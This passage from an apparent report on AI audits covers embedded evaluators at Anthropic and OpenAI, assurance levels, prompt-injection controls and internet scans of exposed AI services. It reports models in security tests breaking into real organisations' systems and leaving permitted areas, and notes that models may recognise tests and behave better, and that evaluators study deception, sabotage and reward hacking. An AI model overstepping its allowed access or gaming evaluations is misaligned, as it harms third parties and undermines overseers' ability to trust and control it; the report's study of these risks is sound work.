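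Repeat readings are harder to adapt to AI audits. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, using the same methods. Some AI checks can be repeated in this way, such as testing whether the wrong account can open a patient's transcript, or how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. Attack results vary between runs, but pollution also varies from day to day, and the accuracy bonus in Gujarat used averages over several pollutants. Random variation is manageable with enough repeats on an unchanged version of the product.

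Weaknesses that nobody has listed are a bigger difficulty. Repeating the auditor's tests won't reveal them, and a bonus for matching results would encourage auditors to concentrate on repeatable tests instead of searching for new weaknesses. Duflo and colleagues mention the theoretical alternative of secretly changing something to see whether the auditor reports it. This should be easier with software than with a factory. A regulator could have someone plant an overly broad permission in a copy of the notes software and record which auditors find it. The test would still cover only the kinds of weakness that someone thought to plant.

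Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only three were qualified to audit an advanced AI model, a provider would have a one in three chance of getting its favourite, and each auditor could expect to meet the same few clients again. Auditors in a small market may protect their reputations more carefully because each has more to lose, but Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States auditors have not reliably produced accurate reports even in very concentrated markets. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI audits, but they would bring back some of the familiarity between auditor and client, which was associated with fewer reported violations in the supplier audits.

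An AI auditor also depends more on the firm's cooperation than a pollution auditor does. A pollution auditor needs about a day at the factory and access to its chimney and drains. An AI auditor may need the model's internal records, the safeguards' settings and hours of staff time, and the provider can delay or limit all of these. An auditor the provider chose and trusts may therefore see more than one a regulator assigned at random. Random assignment without enforceable access could produce reports that are more honest but contain less information.

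Auditors can also miss faults for reasons unrelated to money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the product is likely to share its blind spots. If the product's own checks and the AI auditor each miss a fifth of all faults, both will miss 4 percent when their misses are independent, but 12 percent when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A repeat audit using the same model could agree with the first because both missed the same faults, and a Gujarat-style bonus would then pay auditors for a shared mistake.

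## Audits and security spending at model providers

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

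In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the companies, with access to internal records and staff. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each has negotiated its own terms.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic can't veto the results, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants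 s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) on the French site Clubic.

METR published two reports in November that show how these terms work. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other internal data. This is only one case, but it shows that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public.

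The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

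Anthropic said that the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to give the committee the full report. White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

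Redactions had mattered less a few months earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Except where the report says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The comparison is rough because the two exercises covered different subjects, but evaluators who see more confidential information will probably have more that they can't publish.

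Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which covers red-teaming, alignment assessments (tests of whether a model does what its developers intend) and tests of the model's safeguards. The announcement says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, but that no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report their findings.

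Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It says the money should come from pooled or government funds, but these don't exist yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which makes it hard to call Accenture a third party in the ISO/IEC sense. A large customer has a reason to want faults found, but it may also dislike a report that casts doubt on a tool its staff and clients depend on. Anthropic's payments add the conflict of interest that field studies have found in other industries.

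Anthropic's own criteria for independence are stricter on one point. Under them, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Accenture meets this standard, because that depends on how much losing one client would matter to a very large firm.

### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI named its first four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the four assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

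The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on the OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at a task, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and conversations with researchers |
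| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that its own tests and monitors missed | Versions of the model saved during training, with records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models and their unedited reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, and safety documents |
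| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |

Goodfire's findings, unlike the others', are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the job looks a lot like contract work. In this report's terms, that makes it closer to prevention than to an audit, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

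Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves each staff member. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. The two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but still have details to settle.

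OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. If the tests showed that the model deceives its users, the public report would omit the finding, and readers could not tell whether the model had passed. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions.

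Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to delay publication or to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

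The rule about employees lets OpenAI decide whether a staff member's account of a failed safeguard becomes public evidence. This is a drawback because staff are often the first to know that a safeguard doesn't work, and their accounts are most useful when the records don't show the problem. The rule does protect OpenAI from an employee's mistake or grudge, and the right to report a refusal gives the company some reason not to refuse too often.

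These terms are still more open than those OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved its assessors' publications. The contract excerpts in that post treat both the contract's terms and the results of tests on unreleased models as confidential. An assessor bound by such a clause could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to leave out. Apollo and Transluce can now describe their limits, which at least lets readers decide how much weight to give a favourable report.

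### What an outsider can conclude from an audit

The proposal for frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues includes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels do not measure how safe the company is, so a thorough audit of a reckless company could reach a high level.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies fairly heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An outsider could conclude that the system does roughly what the company says, if the company was honest with the auditor. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the whole company. An outsider could then draw a conclusion about how the company handles safety, including for models it has not released.

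AAL-3 comes closer to checking every relevant system, process and risk while relying on few assumptions. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions.

Suppose a provider claims that it monitors every internal use of its models. An AAL-1 auditor might check the logs the provider hands over. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview staff and look for teams whose work doesn't appear in the logs. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the provider is not running a hidden copy of the model elsewhere, which is much harder.

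In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommended research and pilots to make them so.

Transluce's pilot probably belongs at AAL-1, because it is short, covers selected tests and leaves OpenAI in control of further access. Apollo's and METR's work at OpenAI goes deeper, but each covers a narrow set of questions. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because employee-like access makes it less dependent on what the company chooses to show it. But AAL-2 also calls for a broad view of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditing as a whole to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, while METR's November reports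 deal with the automation of AI research. None of these arrangements could rule out deception by a determined company.

The scale measures what the auditor can conclude. Others can check less than that, and redactions reduce what they can check further. METR may have had excellent grounds for its finding about the pace of Anthropic's research, but readers have to take most of them on trust. Outsiders have no way to check the finding that is comparable to the repeat readings in Gujarat.

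Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A builder that relies on a provider's audit would therefore need to know which version of the model the auditor examined.

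### Could one audit serve every builder?

An audit of the provider could save builders a lot of duplicated work. Suppose 50 builders use the same model, each wants to know how well it resists hidden instructions in documents, and a good test costs $40,000. If each builder pays for its own test, they spend $2 million in total on much the same information. If the provider commissions one test and shares the results, the cost is $40,000, or $800 per builder. In Tsoy's model, a minimum requirement for the provider saves work in the same way.

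How much a shared audit would really save depends on what it tests. Weaknesses that come with the model are good candidates for a shared test. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks that worked on a model in one piece of software often failed in another. Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards that an auditor has approved. A shared audit would therefore replace only the part of each builder's testing that doesn't depend on its own product.

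Current audits also mostly cover different risks from those that concern companies building products on the models. A company that sells software for medical notes, for example, wants to know how often the model invents a diagnosis, or whether an instruction hidden in a referral letter can hijack it. Apollo, METR and Transluce are looking at deception, sabotage and loss of control during training and internal use. These risks are serious and a builder cannot check them itself, but the reports will not replace much of the testing it has to do. Accenture's work may be more useful to builders, because it includes tests of safeguards and draws on experience of how businesses use AI.

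Builders also need to see the results. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. A hospital software firm would normally get only the summary or redacted version. A provider could share more with its customers under a confidentiality agreement, and would have reason to if a better audit let it charge more.

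### Two objections to the present approach

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

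All three concerns apply to the embedded evaluators. Each provider agrees to the questions, so it can choose ones whose answers it doesn't mind seeing published. An assessment of sabotage during training doesn't help a patient with a wrong diagnosis on file. And a provider can mention its evaluators when asked about any safety problem, even one they have never examined. Providers may still be choosing the questions in good faith, since they and many researchers believe that loss of control is the most consequential risk. If it is, it makes sense to start there.

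Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could clearly verify or refute (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. She would like the evidence itself to be public, since a field can't develop standards if everyone has to rely on private judgement.

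This is a stronger objection to calling the work an audit than to doing it. Much of what the evaluators do has no written criteria to check against and is closer to research. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report fits the definition of an audit better because Anthropic had set a threshold and METR could check whether the models had crossed it. But Cotra's argument makes the redactions look more harmful, because they withhold evidence both from people who want to check METR's conclusion and from other researchers who might have found a better way to measure the risk.

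Security is easier to audit than loss of control, because a successful attack is fairly clear evidence of a weakness. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Recognizing these as faults required no theory of AI risk, and a company can fix them and invite the attacker to try again.

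### Prices, budgets and staff

The largest published figure is for Anthropic's work with Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year, to build capacity for evaluation. The figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture, what a single assessment costs, or how much of the money would have gone to testing anyway.

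OpenAI said in its 2025 post that it offers all of its outside assessors payment in money, free use of its models, or both, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. The post gives no amounts. Transluce's pilot involves no fee. Transluce's donors or other funders pay for the staff, and OpenAI pays for the computing power and its own employees' time.

The number of people involved is clearer, with six from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo at OpenAI. These twelve people are few compared with the two companies' workforces, and they can't follow everything that happens there. They may still find a lot, since one person found several vulnerabilities in three weeks.

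These figures aren't enough to estimate what an audit of a provider costs, so nobody can use them to check whether the fees cover a proper audit, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Builders also can't use them to work out how much of what they pay for a model goes to audits.

### Security work that every builder shares

Some of a provider's security spending helps builders even without an audit report. One example is a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. OpenAI announced in *Security on the path to AGI* (March 2025) that it would pay up to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, five times its previous maximum. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different kinds of forbidden request.

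With a bounty, the provider pays only for flaws that someone finds. Bounties also attract people the provider would never have thought to hire. But bounty hunters choose what to attack, so a month without reported flaws may mean that the model is secure or that nobody tried very hard. An auditor, by contrast, has to report on what it examined even if it finds nothing.

When a provider fixes a flaw in a hosted model, every builder using that model benefits. A builder that runs its own copy of an open model has to install the fix itself. Reports of flaws may also be useful to rival providers, since many attacks work on more than one company's model. A provider that keeps a report to itself protects its own customers but leaves its rivals' customers exposed.

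Researchers who look for flaws without an invitation take a legal risk, because their work can break a provider's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith research if the researcher follows established good practice. A safe harbour costs a provider little compared with a large audit, and it could bring in reports from builders, who see how the model fails in real products.

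Anthropic has also worked on software it doesn't own. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), it announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. Such a proof shows that a program has a property on every input the proof covers, whereas a test shows this only for the inputs someone tried. Writing these proofs has traditionally been very slow. The proofs for seL4, the operating-system kernel that Alhindi used to restrict an agent's tools, took 20 person-years.

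Each proof covers only what it states. The proof for one library, used with RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover longer inputs or other kinds of fault, and no proof about a library can show that a medical note is accurate.

Open-source libraries are a public good in the strict sense, because Anthropic's competitors can use the improved versions for free. The simple theory of free riding predicts that a company will spend too little on them, but not necessarily nothing. Anthropic may use some of these libraries itself, and the project is a good advertisement for what Claude can do. The project also fits Varian's best-shot case unusually well, because once one company has proved a property of a library, nobody else needs to prove it again until the code changes.

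### When the tester causes the harm

Giving outsiders access can create a risk. In 2026, AI models from four providers got into the systems of real organisations during security tests run by one company, Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on the cases involving Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Google later confirmed three more cases from May.

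The tests asked models to break into simulated systems. According to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. A made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta giving a similar explanation for its own incident. Irregular stressed that no model had made a sophisticated escape from a secure environment.

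Anthropic found its three incidents by reading transcripts. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July. Google knew about its cases in July but did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said they did not warrant disclosure and that its model had stopped each time after identifying the system as a real company's.

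A separate incident suggests that the problem extends beyond one careless vendor. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was running a similar exercise and had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. Models from OpenAI and another company went outside the permitted area in 19 events, two of which involved OpenAI's models. The institute had not clearly told the models what they could use the internet for. It detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

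To measure how dangerous a model can be, a tester often has to switch off some of the provider's safeguards. Anthropic's models, for example, ran without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, although they kept their safety training. Preventing harm then depends more on the tester's own isolation and monitoring, and a mistake in either may be enough to cause harm. The same mistake becomes more serious as models become more capable.

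Sharing a tester saves providers money for the same reason that sharing an audit does, but it also exposes them all to the tester's mistakes. If the four companies had each used a different vendor, a single faulty set-up would probably have affected only one of them. However, one repair at Irregular protected all of its clients, and a vendor with several clients can warn the others when one finds a problem. Providers could keep most of the saving and reduce the risk by having someone else check the vendor's test environment before a test starts.

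The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to the tests and gained no special benefit from them, yet they had to deal with the results. In the case involving OpenAI, Irregular found no effect beyond the website's own data. The full cost of an audit still includes harm of this kind, which is not included in the auditor's fee or the provider's budget.

Testers also attract human attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither attack exposed sensitive information, but it increased its security spending afterwards. An evaluator that holds confidential material from several providers is an attractive target because one break-in could expose material from all of them.

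Much of an evaluator's security spending is the same whether the evaluator has one client or ten, so it burdens small organisations most. If providers require very strong security before they give access, only a few large evaluators may qualify, which would make it harder to assign evaluators at random.

Auditors can avoid part of the problem by working on the provider's premises. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices, and METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment, so the most sensitive material can stay on systems the provider secures. The provider then pays more of the security cost, which is reasonable because it has to protect that material anyway. But the evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating for their machines, and the company could in principle see what they are looking for.

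## Audits and security at application builders

Security checks at a company that makes notes software for clinics usually start with a customer, and are unlikely to involve on-site evaluators from METR. Before a hospital signs a contract, its security team sends a long questionnaire or asks for a recent audit report. The company buys the audit partly to find its own weaknesses and partly to avoid answering the same questions for every hospital.

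Builders can choose among several standards, and four of them differ a good deal in what the auditor looks at.

| Standard | What the auditor examines | Period | Does it cover the provider's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls that protect customers' data | One date (Type 1), or usually 3 to 12 months (Type 2) | Usually not |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI work | Three-year certificate with yearly follow-up audits | Only the builder's oversight of its supplier |
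| AI Controls Matrix | A long list of AI security controls, divided by type of firm | At least one independent assessment a year | Yes, but in a separate audit of the provider |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's controls, and its behaviour under attack | One-year certificate with tests every quarter | Only as part of the agent |

SOC 2 comes from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA. The auditor always examines security, and the builder can add other subjects such as privacy. For a Type 2 report, the auditor takes samples from the whole period the report covers. The auditor might, for example, pick 25 employees who left the builder and check how quickly their accounts were closed. The report lists each control, how the auditor tested it and any exceptions, so a hospital can learn much more from reading it than from the SOC 2 logo on the builder's website.

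Accountants call the model provider a subservice organisation, meaning a supplier whose controls affect the customer's data. The builder can leave the provider's controls out of its SOC 2 report and state what it assumes the provider does, or include them if the provider cooperates with the builder's auditor. If they are left out, a hospital that wants to know about them has to read the provider's SOC 2 report too. That report covers matters such as who can open stored transcripts, but usually not how often the model follows an instruction hidden in a referral letter.

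ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 is for managing information security. The auditor checks whether the builder assesses the risks of its software, assigns responsibility for them, oversees its suppliers and corrects problems. The standard sets no maximum error rate for medical notes, so a builder could do all of this, decide that two invented diagnoses per thousand notes are acceptable, and keep its certificate.

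AIUC-1 is newer and narrower, and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also works on insurance for AI agents. Testers review documents, attack the agent, and look for harmful or invented output. They test the provider's model along with the builder's software, since the two run together, but they do not examine how the provider trained the model. If the provider changes the model the day after a test, almost three months may pass before the next test. Still, AIUC-1 is the closest of the four to the whole-product testing that the experiments on combined updates support.

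### One control in two audits

The AI Controls Matrix, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, has separate auditing instructions for each type of firm. Its input validation control requires a firm to check what goes into the system and to filter, change or block hostile material. This control is worded the same for builders and providers, but auditors get different instructions for each.

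The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that the builder has filters designed for attacks on AI and keeps them up to date. In the notes software, these include the filter that scans a referral letter before the model reads it. Auditors should also confirm that red teams regularly attack the application, including in other languages and through images or sound, and that the builder fixes what they find.

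If the filter misses the hidden instruction, the letter reaches the model, and protection then depends on the provider's safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) contain much the same steps for this control, applied to the model. The auditor checks for model-level protection, red-team tests of the model's robustness, and improvements to the model after those tests.

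Responsibility passes from one firm to the other when the software sends the letter to the model. Under the steps for this control, neither auditor has to look at what the other found, so the usual gap between an application audit and a model audit remains.

Other controls close part of this gap. The builder's auditor should confirm that audit plans cover third-party dependencies, which would include the model. The provider's auditor should check that the provider documents changes between versions, which a builder needs to know to decide when to test again. The control on independent assessments requires the builder's auditor to confirm that the cloud host had its own security audit, but not that the model provider did, so a hospital would be wise to ask for that confirmation itself.

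The matrix also has a control for model output. It mentions "failure patterns", which could include an invented diagnosis, but the audit steps focus on security faults, such as output that carries an attack into another program. An auditor could follow every step without comparing a note with what the patient said.

### Why a fixed fee weighs more on a small builder

Most published prices for these audits come from firms that sell audits or software for passing them, so the prices are a poor basis for comparison. The figures here are illustrative and reflect the assumption that some of the work, such as agreeing the scope, reading the policies and writing the report, takes about the same time for every builder.

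| Illustrative figures | Small builder | Large builder |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $1 million | $200 million |
| Auditor's fee | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Staff time at $75 an hour | $30,000 (400 hours) | $150,000 (2,000 hours) |
| Total cost of the audit | $60,000 | $270,000 |
| Share of revenue | 6% | 0.135% |

The large builder pays 4.5 times as much for its audit but has 200 times the revenue, so the small builder spends about 44 times as large a share of its revenue on the audit. If each builder spends a tenth of its revenue on safety, including the audit, the small one has $40,000 left for clinical testing and for fixing whatever the auditor found, while the large one has more than $19.7 million.

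The audit also saves a small builder less. If each hospital's questionnaire takes 40 hours to answer, it costs the builder $3,000. An audit report that replaces the questionnaires would pay for itself once the small builder had 20 hospitals as customers, or the large builder had 90. A small builder with eight hospitals would spend $24,000 answering questionnaires, so it would buy the $60,000 audit only if the hospitals insisted on it or it expected to win new customers.

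If they do insist, the small builder has a strong reason to look for the cheapest auditor, and a hospital may not be able to tell a cheap audit from a thorough one. Factories in Gujarat were in a similar position under the old system. Hospitals could reduce this incentive somewhat by agreeing to accept a single report, or by asking small builders to test only the parts of the product that could do the most harm. A lower standard of safety would be harder to justify, because a wrong note from a ten-person company is just as bad for the patient as one from a large company.

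### What builders publish about testing

Most SOC 2 reports are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used public documents, had a second person review every entry, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes.

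The 2025 AI Agent Index found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents it covers, and the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Compliance standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 were much more common, and only five agents had none documented. HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models, is typical of the business products. HubSpot lists its certifications and names the company that tested the product's security by trying to break in, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

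The few exceptions all come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train their own models. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex had documented third-party testing. Four products had a safety report that covered the agent as well as its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. No builder that buys its model from another firm appears in either group, although most agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

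This could mean that builders are free riding on the providers' testing, or that they test their products and keep the results private. Staufer and colleagues can't tell which is true, because they ran no tests of their own and only four companies sent substantive comments. They also left out tests of the underlying model, so a builder got no credit for choosing a well-tested model.

The sample also favours large companies and popular products, and it excludes software made for a single field, such as tools for writing medical notes. Small builders may well publish less than the firms in the Index, although a hospital can often get unpublished documents from a supplier.

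The Index shows that builders pass safety work on to their customers. For seven of the 13 business platforms, the builders describe safeguards that customers can set up but no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a hijacked agent can reach). A customer that configures an agent, such as a hospital or bank, then has to know which safeguards it needs.

### What scans from outside can find

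An internet scan needs no cooperation from the builder. It can find software that anyone can reach without a password, or old versions with known flaws.

One cause of such exposure is the way suppliers divide responsibility for security. *InferD* (2026) describes a pattern in which developers of programs that run AI models on a company's own servers assume the network is trusted, and leave it to whoever installs the program to keep strangers out. Ray's control panel, for example, has no login by design because its makers expect a firewall around it, so the panel is open if the builder doesn't add one.

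In April 2025, Hou, Han and colleagues used a search engine for internet-connected machines to look for 15 such programs and found 320,102 publicly reachable services (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). They then sent requests to a sample from each category. Many let strangers use important functions without logging in.

The total of 320,102 services overstates the number of careless builders. Nearly half were copies of Ollama, which people often use to run a model at home, and more than 210,000 had no valid domain name, which suggests that many were experiments. The total also includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may not have been used with a language model.

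A later scan by Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2 percent had an HTTP authentication gate, a basic form of login. Some of the others may check users in another way. The smaller total doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because the two scans used different methods.

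Connectors between models and other software are another weak point. Many builders use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent read files, search a database or run commands. A small program called an MCP server sits between the agent and each tool. In July 2026, the independent security researcher Padilla tested 414 internet-reachable MCP servers and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Of these servers, 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, a standard way of checking who is asking for access.

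In a census a month later, *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found a related problem at a much lower rate. Of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry whose source code he scanned, 9.57 percent were open to the network without authentication. The two results are compatible because Padilla looked only at servers already on the internet, while many in the registry run on the user's own computer, where strangers can't reach them. A server without OAuth may also use another kind of login, and some servers are meant to be public.

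Kraishan checked the scanner against 414 hand-labelled findings, a check most such studies omit. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1 to about 7.6 percent.

The more troubling result for auditors is how often servers change. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed what they offered, 40.6 percent without notice. Another 4.2 percent had moved to a different host while keeping the same identity in the registry, and the protocol does not alert users. A builder could pass an audit with a harmless calendar connector and be running something quite different a month later. Padilla found even faster turnover, with 41.6 percent of confirmed servers gone within three days.

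### Scans by companies that sell security

Security vendors publish the most alarming numbers, and they also sell products to fix the problems. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) reports Orca Security's finding that 81.2 percent of companies running AI software packages had at least one known vulnerability. The 99.9 percent in the title refers to alerts, and a single company can have thousands of them. If Orca counted only alerts that were still open, nearly all of them would be unpatched by definition.

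Alger (2025), in *65% of the Forbes AI 50 List Leaked Sensitive Information*, reports that Wiz, another vendor, found that 65 percent of the private AI companies on a Forbes list of 50 had leaked sensitive information. These companies are well funded, so a lack of money can't fully explain poor security.

The largest recent scan of AI companies is by Black Kite, which rates the security of suppliers. It examined 18,160 companies from the outside and flagged 34.2 percent for at least one critical unpatched vulnerability. In November 2026, it announced "widespread security gaps" across the AI supply chain (Black Kite, 2026). Its research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, more carefully called each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole" in an interview with Hinton for *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (2026).

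Caution is necessary because Black Kite mostly matched version numbers. If a company appeared to run version 2.1 of a program, and that version had a known flaw, Black Kite flagged the company. But a developer can fix a flaw without changing the version number, and the flawed feature may be switched off.

Black Kite tested directly for one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets an attacker knock a website offline, but only if the site uses a feature called HTTP/2. Judging by version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to be exposed. The test confirmed the exposure at 963, found the feature switched off at 1,059, and was inconclusive at the other 880. Of the companies with a conclusive result, 48 percent were exposed. Applying the same correction to the headline figure would lower it to about 16 percent, but Dikbiyik considers Rapid Reset a stricter case than the other flaws, and he described no similar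 test for them. The true share could be anywhere from well below a third to close to a third.

Black Kite found records of stolen employee logins at 1.7 percent of companies with ten or fewer staff and at 47.3 percent of those with 251 to 1,000. The larger companies have many more computers to infect, so this comparison is also easy to misread. Suppose the small companies have five employees on average and the larger ones 500, and every employee is equally likely to lose a login. A rate of 1.7 percent at the small companies would then imply about 82 percent at the larger ones. The reported 47.3 percent is lower, so on those assumptions the larger companies protect each employee better. Black Kite has not calculated the rate per employee.

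Nearly half of the companies with a known headcount had ten or fewer employees. Audits cost these firms the most relative to revenue. The scan figures don't separate audited companies from the rest, so they can't show whether the small firms that bought an audit have fewer flaws. Black Kite could probably find out by comparing its flags with the certificates that companies display, ideally among firms of similar size. Even then, any difference might not be due to the audits, because careful companies may be more likely to buy them.

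### LiteLLM's certificates and the accusations against Delve

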